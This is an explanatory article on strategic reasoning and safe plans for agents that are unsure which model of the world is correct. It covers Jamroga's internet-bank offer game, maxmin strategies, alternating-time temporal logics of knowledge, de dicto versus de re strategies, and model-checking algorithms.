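# Agents with several models of the world: strategic reasoning and safe plans under model uncertainty

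## Agents, models and safe plans

In computer science and economics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program that answers a bank's customers. Most agents share their world with other agents, so the result of an action depends partly on what the others do. To plan, an agent needs a model of its environment that specifies what may or will follow each action, including how other agents will respond. The model may be wrong, and research on strategic reasoning under model uncertainty is about agents in this position, especially those that keep several models and look for plans that are safe whichever model is right. This research draws on game theory, machine learning, and logics of knowledge and ability.

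The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action, its goal, or whether its behaviour is "aggressive" or "defensive". In fictitious play, one of the oldest examples, dating from 1951, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and treats those proportions as the opponent's strategy. A fuller model also covers the parts of the world that are not agents, such as the weather or the state of a road.

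### The bank game

A game small enough to work through by hand comes from a paper of 2003. Wojciech Jamroga, in *Safer Decisions Against A Dynamic Opponent*, has a software agent deal with the customers of an imaginary internet bank. In each round the agent makes a risky, a normal or a safe offer, and the customer accepts it honestly, cheats or skips it. The bank's payoffs are these:

| Offer | Accept | Cheat | Skip |
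|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 30 | −100 | 0.5 |
| Normal | 10 | −30 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A skipped offer still earns the bank a little, for instance from advertising. In his first experiments, Jamroga also assumes that a customer's inclinations do not depend on the offer, so someone who cheats on a large offer is just as likely to cheat on a small one. He concedes that this is a rough simplification, but it lets the agent learn equally much about all three offers from every answer.

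Suppose the agent has counted a customer's past answers to get a profile of 70% accept, 10% cheat and 20% skip. It can then calculate each offer's expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. For the risky offer this is 0.7 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 11.1. The normal offer's expected payoff is 4.1 and the safe offer's is 0.45, so the agent makes the risky offer. If it instead assumes that the customer always cheats, the three values are −100, −30 and 0, so it makes the safe offer.

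An error of ten percentage points is enough to turn the best offer into the worst. If the customer really accepts 60% of the time and cheats 20% of the time, the risky offer loses 1.9 a round on average, while the normal offer earns 0.1 and the safe offer earns 0.4.

### Chance, hidden states and doubtful models

The bank's agent can face three kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance within a known model. Even a perfectly accurate profile gives only the probabilities of what the customer will do next. The second is uncertainty about the current state. For example, the agent may not know whether the person logged in is the account holder or a thief with the password, although it knows well enough how each of them would behave. The third is model uncertainty. The agent has two models of how this customer behaves, the 70/10/20 profile and the assumption of constant cheating, and does not know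 which to believe.

Economists have long distinguished chance from doubt about the model. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a paper in mathematical finance, traces the distinction to work by Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. "Risk" refers to the randomness a model describes, and "uncertainty" to what the model does not capture. Computer scientists often use "aleatoric" for chance and "epistemic" for lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. An article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes four kinds of uncertainty: about the effects of one's own actions, about the state of the environment, about how others will respond, and about one's whole conception of how the world works. The last two overlap when the model includes the other agents.

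An agent can treat model uncertainty as another form of chance by putting a probability on each model and averaging over them. This is the standard Bayesian procedure, and it works when the agent has grounds for the probabilities. In the bank game, let *q* be the probability that the customer is a constant cheat rather than one who follows the 70/10/20 profile. At *q* = 5%, the risky offer is still the best, with an expected payoff of about 5.5. At 15%, it loses about 5.6 a round on average, and the safe offer is the best. With a customer nobody has met before, the agent may have no good reason to prefer one of these values of *q* to the other, even though they lead to different decisions.

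The set of models can also be too small. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) reserves the word "ambiguity" for doubt about which of a set of probabilistic beliefs is correct, assuming that one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) builds a theory of choice for decision makers who put forward a set of models and fear that none of them is correct. An agent that compares the profile with constant cheating faces ambiguity. If the customer cheats only on Fridays, both of the agent's models are misspecified.

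### Learned and worst-case models

The 70/10/20 profile is a learned model, which the agent estimates from observations. Constant cheating is a worst-case model, in which the other side responds to every action in the most harmful way. Chess programs traditionally used a worst-case model, planning against a faultless opponent. As Albrecht and Stone recount, researchers then noticed that real players have biases and limited ability to calculate, and that a program that accounts for these weaknesses can get better results than one that is always designed for perfect play.

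A learned model can fail because it has too little data or because the other agent changes. Jamroga simulated a "malicious" customer who behaves at random for 30 rounds, following fixed probabilities, and then cheats in every round. Suppose the first 30 rounds match those probabilities exactly, with 21 acceptances, 3 cheats and 6 skips, and the agent always makes the risky offer. It earns 333 in those rounds. An agent that relies on plain counts still ranks the risky offer first after two more cheats, so it loses 300 in the next three rounds. The risky and normal offers then tie, and the agent loses another 100 with the risky offer or 30 with the normal one. Only then does the agent rank the safe offer first, after losing nearly all of its earlier profit or more than all of it.

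Learning also has limits in principle. If the other agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, learning its workings from observation is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Albrecht and Stone point out that choosing the most probable of several learned models can also fail, because the comparison gives only relative likelihoods. All the probability can end up on a badly wrong model if the others fit the observations even worse.

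Greater computing power does not reliably help either. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a game between a seeker and a hider, against a program that models how another agent learns. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Prompts and computing budgets differed between some runs, so the scores are weak evidence that size does harm, but they do count against the idea that a larger system will automatically cope better with an opponent.

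The worst-case model needs no data, and its guarantee holds against the malicious customer from the first round. But when the customer is not an enemy, the agent gets less than it could have, which in the bank game is 0.45 a round instead of 11.1. Perfectly rational, all-knowing adversaries are rare, so an agent that always prepares for one will be too cautious with nearly everyone it meets.

### Jamroga's thesis

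Jamroga brought the two kinds of model together in his doctoral thesis, *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, which he defended at the University of Twente in July 2004. He explains that the title has two meanings (Jamroga, 2004). Researchers can describe the same situation with many kinds of formal model, and the first part of the thesis studies several of these, mainly logics that express what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. An agent can also hold competing models itself, and the second part proposes that it may do better to combine them than to rely on one and disregard the rest. Jamroga had put forward this second idea two years earlier in *Multiple Models of Reality and How to Use Them*, which suggested that an agent can hold beliefs it has learned alongside beliefs it assumes.

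Jamroga calls the two kinds "adaptive" and "normative", the latter without any moral sense. The logical models in the first part of the thesis are normative. They generally allow for the worst response from the rest of the world, so they give a lower bound on what the agent can achieve. An agent that learns tries to do better than this bound, but no learning algorithm can guarantee an accurate model. Jamroga wanted agents to adapt without giving up all of the security that the game-theoretic models provide. In the bank game, the agent does this with a weighted combination, where the weights depend on its trust in the profile. His evidence came from simulations with very simple models and learning methods, and he listed both limitations among the work still to do.

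An agent has reason to keep separate models when the customer may change. With a single merged model, it would have to discard what it has learned and start again each time something looked suspicious. With two models, it can rely on the cautious one for a while and return to the profile later. The models may also differ in structure (one a table of probabilities, the other a list of worst outcomes), and then it is unclear how to merge them. Jamroga grants that in the simplest case, where the customer never changes and both models have the same form, the agent could instead start from the cautious assumption and revise it as observations come in.

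He compares this with driving on a motorway. A driver trusts that nobody will drive the wrong way down the lane, since otherwise no one would go faster than 20 kilometres an hour. When nearby cars start to behave oddly, the driver slows down before finding out why, and a few days later drives the same road with the original assumptions.

### Possible worlds, strategies and payoffs

Logicians describe what an agent knows in terms of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. Two worlds are indistinguishable for an agent if it would have the same information in both. The agent knows a fact if that fact holds in every world it cannot distinguish from the actual one.

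Matching pennies, a game Jamroga uses in the thesis, shows how this affects planning. One player lays down a coin, heads or tails up, and then a second player does the same. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player can see the first coin, they can always win by showing the opposite side. If the first coin stays covered, the second player can't distinguish the world with heads from the world with tails, so any strategy they can carry out must prescribe the same action in both. Game theorists and logicians call such a strategy uniform. Showing heads loses in one world and showing tails loses in the other, so the second player has no plan that is certain to win.

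A strategy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. With a pure strategy, the agent takes one definite action in each situation, while with a mixed strategy it chooses the action at random with set probabilities. If the winner of matching pennies gets 1 and the loser 0, the second player risks a payoff of 0 with any uniform pure strategy. A player who tosses the coin instead has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the opponent does.

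The toss is that player's maxmin strategy, the strategy whose worst-case expected payoff is highest. Write *u*(*s*, *b*) for the expected payoff of strategy *s* when the other side responds with *b*. For each *s* the agent finds the response *b* that makes *u*(*s*, *b*) smallest, and it then picks the *s* for which this smallest value is greatest. In the bank game the worst cases of the three offers are −100, −30 and 0. The safe offer is therefore maxmin, and a mixture cannot improve on it, because any share of risky or normal offers loses money against a cheat. Other games do reward mixing. Jamroga's 2003 paper includes this one:

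| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| a3 | 2 | 0 | −10 |

Among single actions, a1 has the best worst-case payoff, −1. An agent that plays a1, a2 and a3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has an expected payoff of 0 against each column. The safest mixture must include a3, even though a3 looks by far the most dangerous action on its own.

The usual formal model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. Suppose that a bank customer with the 70/10/20 profile returns for another round with probability 0.2 after a risky offer, 0.8 after a normal one and 0.9 after a safe one, and that customers who leave never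 come back. If an agent always makes the same offer, its expected total payoff is the expected payoff per round divided by the probability that the customer leaves after a round. Risky offers have the highest expected payoff in a single round, but their expected total is 11.1 / 0.8, or about 13.9, compared with 4.1 / 0.2 = 20.5 for normal offers and 0.45 / 0.1 = 4.5 for safe ones.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. If customers return after a normal offer with probability 0.5 rather than 0.8, that offer's total falls to 8.2 and the risky offer is again the best. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that Markov decision processes and their standard extensions represent chance well enough but do not deal robustly with ignorance about the probabilities themselves.

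### Four meanings of "safe"

The term "safe plan" has at least four meanings in the literature. In the logics of ability, a safe plan succeeds in every case the agent considers possible. Such a plan cannot fail within the model, and whether one exists depends on the goal. If the bank's goal is never to lose money in a round, the safe offer achieves it against all three responses. If the goal is to earn at least 0.5 in every round, no offer guarantees it, because the safe offer earns 0 against a cheat.

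When game theorists call a strategy safe, they usually mean that it is a maxmin strategy. Every finite game has one, even a game with no infallible plan, such as covered matching pennies, but the payoff it guarantees may be low.

A weaker requirement is that the expected loss stay within a limit. Albrecht and Stone describe several methods for computing "safe" responses to an opponent model, often with a parameter between 0 and 1. At one extreme the agent trusts the model fully, and at the other it falls back on something like the maxmin strategy. Suppose the bank will tolerate an expected loss of at most 5 a round against the worst customer. It can make the risky offer 5% of the time and the safe offer otherwise, which earns about 0.98 a round if the profile is right. If it instead makes the normal offer one time in six, it risks the same loss but earns about 1.06. The normal offer is therefore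 better for a bank that must limit its expected loss, although the risky offer itself has a much higher expected payoff.

"Safe" can also mean that failure is improbable. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, in its second edition, describes the underlying choice as one between an action that usually turns out well but sometimes ends in disaster, and an action that leads to either extreme less often and mostly has a mediocre result. In this sense, a bank that accepts losses in up to 10% of rounds may call the risky offer safe, given the profile. The limit ignores the size of the losses, so the normal offer, which also loses in 10% of rounds, does no better on this test even though its losses are less than a third as large.

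Each of these judgements holds only relative to the models the agent considers. This applies to the worst case as well as to the probability of failure, which comes directly from the profile. The payoff table has three columns, so "whatever the customer does" means whichever of those three actions the customer picks. If a customer found a way to use the safe offer to empty another account, costing the bank 50, the table would need a fourth column. The safe offer's worst case would then be −50, a possibility that neither of the agent's models included.

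## Knowing that a safe plan exists and knowing which plan it is

In covered matching pennies, the second player has a winning reply to heads and a winning reply to tails, but no plan that is certain to win. An early logic of knowledge and strategic ability did not capture this difference. It allowed proofs that an agent could do something, and even that the agent knew it could, when the agent had no way of doing it. Attempts to fix this have produced a precise account of what an agent must know before it can use an infallible plan.

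### Concurrent game structures

Logicians often describe a world with several agents as a concurrent game structure. This consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions available to each agent in each state, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for every combination of actions. The agents choose their actions at the same time. Because the transitions are deterministic, chance events must be modelled as the actions of an extra agent. For example, in a card game that Jamroga analyses in his thesis, an agent called "env" deals the cards.

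In an example that Jamroga (2015) calls "Schobbens' Robber" in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, a guard sets a new code for a vault every morning, and a robber tries to open the vault later in the day. A realistic code would have about 20 binary digits, but with a one-digit code, 0 or 1, the structure needs only five states. The right digit opens the vault and the wrong one sets off an alarm. Suppose that the alarm also locks the vault for good, and that the robber, agent *a* below, can wait as long as it likes.

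| State | Guard | Agent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | sets 0 | waits | *zero* |
| *start* | sets 1 | waits | *one* |
| *zero* | waits | enters 0 | *open* |
| *zero* | waits | enters 1 | *locked* |
| *one* | waits | enters 0 | *locked* |
| *one* | waits | enters 1 | *open* |

If the agent waits in *zero* or *one*, the state stays the same. Nothing changes any more once the vault is open or locked.

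### What ATL formulas mean

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to describe what agents can bring about in such structures. Its characteristic formulas begin with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a group of one or more agents:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ("next") means that A can make sure that φ is true in the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ ("always") means that A can keep φ true from now on.
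- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ("eventually") means that A can make φ true now or at some later time.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ ("until") means that A can make ψ true at some time and keep φ true until then.

*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) uses the example of a ride in a self-driving taxi. ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩F destination means that the taxi can deliver its passenger, and ⟨⟨passenger⟩⟩(¬dead) U destination means that the passenger can survive the ride. Formulas can also contain other formulas. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨b⟩⟩F φ means that *a* can bring about a state from which *b* can eventually achieve φ.

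The set out(*q*, *s*) consists of every path that can occur from state *q* when the group *A* follows strategy *s* and everyone else acts freely. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, where γ is a "next", "always", "eventually" or "until" goal, is true in *q* if *A* has at least one strategy *s* for which γ holds on every path in out(*q*, *s*). The group fixes its strategy first, so the strategy has to work even against opponents who know it in advance.

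ATL is thus a logic of plans that cannot fail. In the bank game, ⟨⟨bank⟩⟩G(no loss) is true because the bank can make the safe offer in every round. ATL does not use probabilities, so the risky offer counts as unsafe whether the customer cheats one time in ten or every time.

In the vault, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬locked is true in *start* because the agent can wait forever. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is also true in *start*. The strategy is to enter 0 in *zero* and 1 in *one*, which works for an agent that can see the code.

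### Adding knowledge

The robber can't see the code. To represent this, logicians give each agent *a* an indistinguishability relation, written ~ₐ. In the vault, *zero* ~ₐ *one*. The knowledge operator Kₐ means "*a* knows that", and Kₐφ is true in a state *q* if φ is true in every state *q*′ with *q* ~ₐ *q*′.

Every state counts as indistinguishable from itself, so whatever an agent knows is true. An agent whose models are all wrong has beliefs rather than knowledge. In his thesis, Jamroga suggests relaxing the conditions on the indistinguishability relation to cover beliefs too.

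In 2002, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added knowledge operators to ATL to create alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL). It can express, for example, that if Bob knows the combination of a safe, he can open it for as long as the combination stays the same. But ATEL gives the wrong result for the vault. ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is true in *zero*, where entering 0 works, and in *one*, where entering 1 works. The agent considers only these two states possible, so Kₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is true, meaning the agent "knows" that it can open the vault at the next step. Yet whichever digit it enters, the vault locks in one of the two worlds. Kₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is also true in *start*, before the code exists.

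The obvious repair is to allow only uniform strategies, where *s*(*q*) = *s*(*q*′) whenever *q* ~ₐ *q*′. The agent must also have the same actions available in *q* and *q*′, since otherwise it could tell them apart by checking what it can do. Jamroga proposed a version of ATEL along these lines in 2003. This version gives the right answer for *start*, because an agent that must take the same action in *zero* and *one* cannot guarantee that the vault will open.

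However, Kₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open remains true in *zero*. The uniform strategy "always enter 0" works from *zero*, and the uniform strategy "always enter 1" works from *one*, so some uniform strategy succeeds in each world the agent considers possible. Oddly, in *start* the agent has no plan for opening the vault but is certain to have one a moment later, whatever the guard does.

Jamroga found the same oddity in his card game, which uses one Ace, one King and one Queen. The Ace beats the King, the King beats the Queen, and the Queen beats the Ace. The player and "env" each get a card, and the player may then swap theirs for the one left over. In every deal, either keeping or swapping is sure to win, but the player can't tell which.

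### De dicto and de re

The remaining problem lies in the order of "for every world" and "there is a strategy". Jamroga separates two conditions:

- The agent has a strategy *de dicto* for γ in state *q* if, for every *q*′ with *q* ~ₐ *q*′, there is a uniform strategy *s* such that γ holds on every path in out(*q*′, *s*).
- The agent has a strategy *de re* for γ in state *q* if there is a uniform strategy *s* such that, for every *q*′ with *q* ~ₐ *q*′, γ holds on every path in out(*q*′, *s*).

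A strategy de dicto can change from one possible world to the next, while a strategy de re has to work in all of them. An agent with a strategy de re therefore also has one de dicto, but the vault example shows that the reverse can fail. The terms come from the philosophy of language, where Willard Van Orman Quine discussed the difference in 1956. Believing that there are spies is a belief de dicto, and believing of a particular neighbour that she is a spy is a belief de re. Jamroga also connects the two conditions with Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how". An agent with a strategy de dicto knows that it can somehow reach the goal, and an agent with a strategy de re knows how to reach it.

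Only a strategy de re gives the agent a safe plan it can use. With a strategy de dicto, the agent lacks the information to pick the plan that suits the actual world. It could guess, but as in covered matching pennies, no way of guessing guarantees more than an even chance. Still, the agent has learned that it lacks information, not power, so it has a reason to find out the code or ask someone who knows it.

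Suppose the vault has a display that the agent can look at. Looking leads from *zero* to a new state, *seen-0*, and from *one* to another, *seen-1*, and the agent can tell these new states apart. The strategy "look in *zero* and *one*, enter 0 in *seen-0*, enter 1 in *seen-1*" is uniform, since it prescribes the same action in *zero* and *one*. It also opens the vault in both worlds, so the agent now has a strategy de re. Jamroga gives a more serious example, in which a doctor has two treatments for a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases, and a blood test serves the same purpose as the display.

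Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability. Here they are for the goal of eventually opening the vault, with each level implying the ones above it:

| Level of ability | Before the guard sets the code | Afterwards | Afterwards, with a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some strategy, uniform or not, works from the actual state | yes | yes | yes |
| Some uniform strategy works from the actual state | no | yes | yes |
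| The agent has a strategy de dicto | no | yes | yes |
| The agent has a strategy de re | no | no | yes |

Even an agent that meets the condition in the last row may be unable to work out the plan. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a stronger level of ability that involves the agent's own problem-solving, but none of these logics can express it, because they treat an agent as knowing everything that follows from its information. In chess, for example, at least one side has a strategy that guarantees a draw or better. Both players see the whole board, so that side counts as knowing such a strategy de re, although nobody has been able to work one out.

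The same test applies to an agent that doubts its model. Suppose the agent has two models of a vault whose code never changes. Entering 0 opens the vault in one model and locks it in the other. A modeller can combine the two models in a single structure and treat their corresponding states as indistinguishable. A strategy de re is then a plan that reaches the goal under every model the agent has not ruled out. A strategy de dicto requires only that each model have its own infallible plan, which is little help to an agent that doesn't know which model is right.

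### What the agent remembers

A strategy can depend on the current state alone or on the whole history of states. If agents always see the current state, the same ATL formulas are true either way. The choice matters in ATL*, a richer language with goals such as "visit both places, in either order", because an agent without memory has to take the same action whenever it returns to a state.

When agents have limited information, memory matters even for simple goals. Suppose the code is on a note in the next room, and the agent has to walk back to the keypad after reading it. An agent with perfect recall reads the note, returns and enters the digit. An agent without memory has forgotten the digit by the time it returns, so it again cannot tell *zero* from *one*, and its strategy must choose the same action as before. If that action is to go and read the note, the agent will walk back and forth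 forever.

Two histories are indistinguishable for an agent with perfect recall if they have the same length and, at every position, the agent cannot tell the state in one from the state in the other. The agent can therefore count steps as well as remember what it saw. A uniform strategy for such an agent prescribes the same action after any two indistinguishable histories.

While the forgetful agent stands in front of the note, it has a strategy de re, which is to go back and always enter the digit it now sees. So at the keypad it can take a first step, reading the note, after which it knows how to open the vault, but it has no single strategy that covers both stages. In symbols, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is true and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is false. Jamroga points out that this can't happen to an agent with perfect recall, which can always join the two strategies into one.

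If a wrong entry has no consequences, an agent with memory can open the vault even without the note, by entering 0 and then 1. An agent without memory enters the same digit again and again. If the guard sets a new code after every wrong entry, even perfect recall is not enough, because the guard may happen to pick the digit the agent doesn't enter next every time. If the guard chooses at random, the probability of failing for ever is zero, but the agent still has no infallible plan. Jamroga discusses a game with this structure in his thesis and admits that he did not see how to express the difference in his logics.

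He developed those two logics with van der Hoek to repair ATEL. Alternating-time Temporal Observational Logic (ATOL) is for agents with no memory beyond what the current state records, though a modeller can represent an agent that remembers its last few observations by building them into the states. Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic with Recall (ATEL-R*) is for agents that remember everything. In ATEL, an agent can base its actions on the whole history while its knowledge depends only on the current state. ATEL-R* removes this inconsistency by making both depend on the history, so an agent knows what it can infer from what it sees now and what it remembers having seen.

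Both logics can also express who must be able to identify the plan. The ATOL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Obs(*b*) γ means that group A has a uniform strategy that guarantees γ from every state that *b* cannot distinguish from the current one. The agent *b* does not have to belong to A. In the vault, the robber cannot identify its own winning strategy in *zero*, but the guard can identify it for the robber. Jamroga proves more generally in ATEL-R* that an agent has a strategy of the kind ATEL allows exactly when it could succeed with an all-knowing observer giving it hints at every step.

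In one of his examples, two trains share a railway tunnel, and a controller decides which may enter. The controller sees whether each train is away, but it can't distinguish a waiting train from one in the tunnel. When neither train is away, it may need to hold one back, but it can't tell which. Without memory, it has no strategy that always prevents a crash, although it would have one with full information. A signal from train 1 at the right moment lets the controller avoid a crash at the next step, but a single exchange of information at the beginning is not enough to prevent crashes permanently.

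Remembering everything it has seen does not fully solve the controller's problem either. If both trains start away from the tunnel and never arrive at the same moment, the controller can give the first to arrive a green light and keep it green until that train has left. If the trains arrive together, they look alike to it from then on. The controller can handle this case too if it also remembers its last decision, because it then knows which train it let in.

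In his thesis, Jamroga treats perfect recall as an upper bound on what an agent could achieve, which is useful when nobody knows which observations it will keep. To guarantee what a real agent can do, the cautious choice is to assume it has no memory, because any plan that works without memory also works with it, while a plan that relies on perfect recall may fail if the agent forgets something. Perfect recall also makes automatic checking much harder.

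### Testing one strategy in many worlds

ATOL and ATEL-R* need a separate strategy operator for each way of identifying a plan. Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes found a more compact solution, which evaluates formulas in a set of states rather than a single state. In their Constructive Strategic Logic, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true in a set *Q* if the agent has one uniform strategy that guarantees γ from every state in *Q*. A new operator for "constructive knowledge", written **K**ₐ, collects all the states the agent considers possible and evaluates the formula that follows in that set.

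Without a display, Kₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is true in *zero*, because the ordinary operator K allows a different strategy for each of *zero* and *one*, and each state has one that works. **K**ₐ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is false, because no single strategy works for the set {*zero*, *one*}. In this logic, the difference between de dicto and de re is the difference between K and **K**. The logic doesn't need K as a separate operator, because Kₐφ is equivalent to **K**ₐ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ U φ. The empty group ∅ has no strategy to choose, so the formula after **K**ₐ is true only if φ holds in each state on its own.

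Constructive knowledge, unlike ordinary knowledge, can be false. **K**ₐ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open holds in *zero* even though ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is false there. From the agent's point of view no strategy works, although "enter 0" in fact would. This does not happen with positive claims of ability. If an agent constructively knows that it can achieve γ, then it can. Jamroga concludes that knowing how to play lies somewhere between belief and ordinary knowledge.

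Xiaowei Huang and Ron van der Meyden think most of the special operators are unnecessary. In *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (2014), they make each agent's strategy part of the state of the world, alongside the code and the position of the vault door. They then treat the strategy of agent *a* as another agent, σ(*a*), whose only information is which strategy *a* is following. D{*a*, σ(*a*)} φ means that φ follows from the agent's observations together with its own strategy. With a display, an agent that follows the "look first" strategy can deduce from both that the vault will open. It could not deduce this from its observations alone, because they are compatible with its following some other strategy.

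The de re condition then needs only knowledge operators. It requires that, in at least one situation compatible with the agent's observations, the agent follows a strategy from which it can deduce that it will reach the goal. For the vault, the formula is ¬Kₐ¬D{*a*, σ(*a*)} F open.

The same notation can express what an agent would know if it knew another agent's strategy. Suppose the guard always sets the code to 0, and the robber's strategy is to enter 0. D{*a*, σ(*a*)} F open is false in *zero*, because as far as the robber knows, the code might be 1. D{*a*, σ(*a*), σ(*g*)} F open, which adds the strategy of the guard *g*, is true. So a correct model of the guard can turn a guess into an infallible plan. But σ(*g*) stands for the strategy the guard actually follows, so a robber with a mistaken model of the guard has no such guarantee.

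*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) adds variables that stand for states of the world. These let the logic express, for example, that one agent knows which strategy another agent is using. Most earlier logics of knowledge and strategy can't express this, because their states don't record which strategies the agents are using.

### When a group has to find the plan

In a uniform joint strategy, each group member's part depends only on what that member can distinguish. Requiring the group to know that the strategy works can mean different things. With mutual knowledge, every member knows it. With common knowledge, every member also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With distributed knowledge, the members could work it out by pooling their information.

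Jamroga illustrates this with a safe. In one version, the code has three digits and each of three agents can send one of them. The safe opens if all three correct digits arrive at the same moment, and otherwise it locks. Agent 1 knows the first digit and whether the second is the same. Agent 2 knows only whether the second digit matches the first and whether it matches the third. Agent 3 knows the third digit and whether the second is the same.

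Some joint strategy opens the safe, but no agent can identify it alone. Agent 1 can work out the first two digits and agent 3 the last two, while agent 2 doesn't know any digit. Any two of them can work out the full code together. They still can't open the safe without the third, so the group that identifies a plan may be smaller than the group that carries it out. Jamroga also allows for a single leader who finds the plan and gives the orders, and for a "consulting company" that finds the plan but takes no part in carrying it out.

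The usual semantics of ATL with limited information requires mutual knowledge. In Tabatabaei and Jamroga's formal definition, the joint strategy has to work from every state that at least one member considers possible. Distributed knowledge is a weaker requirement, but it assumes that the members can talk before they act. If they can share everything they learn throughout the game, the group behaves like a single agent with all their information.

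Even common knowledge of which plans win may not be enough for players to coordinate. In a cooperative variant of matching pennies from Jamroga's thesis, two players win if they show the same side of their coins. It is common knowledge that showing heads together wins and that showing tails together wins. Without further communication, the players can still lose by picking different winning plans. They need to agree before the game on a rule for choosing among these plans, such as taking the first in alphabetical order.

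### When information or the game changes

Looking at a display removes all doubt about a one-digit code, but information often comes in parts. Tabatabaei and Jamroga measure an agent's remaining uncertainty by the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities it can't rule out. A code of 20 binary digits allows 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million, so the uncertainty is 20 bits. If the agent sees 19 of the digits, only 1 bit remains, and its chance of guessing the code rises from about one in a million to one in two. The agent still fails the de re condition, because it has no plan that is certain to work.

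The measure is also useful for specifying secrecy requirements. Tabatabaei and Jamroga describe a voter who answers two referendum questions on one ballot while someone tries to coerce her. Even without knowing either answer, the coercer may have narrowed the four possible ballots down to two. A formula that requires 2 bits of uncertainty about the pair of answers rules this out. Ordinary knowledge operators can express the same requirement, but the formulas can be exponentially longer.

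These logics all describe what agents can do in a fixed game. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding operators that change the game itself, so that a designer could check a claim such as "the system is safe now and will still be safe after this update". The paper's example is a contract under which Anna and Brita swap two assets. Suppose Anna can guarantee that the swap goes through once both have made their deposits. If an upgrade lets either party reject the swap, Anna loses this guarantee because Brita can refuse. If φ means that Anna has the guarantee, the formula [add_reject]¬φ means that she does not have it after the upgrade.

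The proposal is a research agenda with only a few finished logics behind it. One of these, dynamic coalition logic, deals with granting and revoking agents' abilities. Another, the logic for ATL model-building (LAMB), combines small changes, such as adding a state or redirecting a transition, into larger ones. Galimullin and colleagues also want to check whether any permitted update could make a system unsafe, and to have a computer construct an update that repairs a faulty system. They warn that it can be possible to prove that a suitable update exists without finding it.

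Galimullin and colleagues borrow the idea from dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how information changes what agents know. A public announcement there removes every state where it is false. If the guard truthfully announced that the code was 0, the state *one* would disappear, and "enter 0" would become a strategy de re. But they deliberately leave agents' knowledge out of their proposal. In a logic without indistinguishability relations, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open is already true in *zero*, so an update that installs a display on the vault doesn't change its truth there. To represent what the robber gains from the display, a logic would have to update the game and track which states the robber can tell apart.

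## Checking by computer whether an agent has a safe plan

The vault has only five states, so a person can check by hand whether the robber has a plan. Models of real systems can have millions of states, so checking them requires a program. Model checking is an automatic procedure that takes a formal model, one of its states and a formula, and decides whether the formula is true in that state. If the formula begins with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the same run can also produce the group's plan.

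Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published the standard algorithm for ATL, and Jamroga adapted it in his thesis so that it returns a strategy as well as an answer. Other researchers had already used model checking for planning with computation tree logic (CTL), which describes possible futures but has no operators for what agents can bring about. An ATL formula also specifies which agents must carry out the plan.

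### Working backwards from the goal

The algorithm repeats one operation, called *pre*. Given a group A and a set of states Q, it finds every state from which A can force the next state to be in Q. Write *o*(*q*, *σ*, *τ*) for the state that follows *q* when A chooses the joint action *σ* and everyone else chooses *τ*. Then pre(A, Q) contains *q*, paired with *σ*, if *o*(*q*, *σ*, *τ*) is in Q for every possible *τ*. The algorithm uses this operation differently for each kind of goal:

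- **Next.** For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, find the states where φ is true and apply *pre* once.
- **Eventually.** For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, start with the states where φ is true. Add every state that *pre* finds for the current set, and note the choice that goes with it. Repeat until no new states appear.
- **Always.** For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, start with the same states, but remove every state that *pre* does not find for the current set. Repeat until no more states drop out.
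- **Until.** For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ, start with the states where ψ is true and let the set grow as for "eventually", but add only states where φ is true.

A fixed point is a set that another round leaves unchanged. The algorithm always reaches one, because a finite model has only finitely many states to add or remove. If a formula contains other formulas, the algorithm evaluates the innermost ones first and treats the results as labels on the states.

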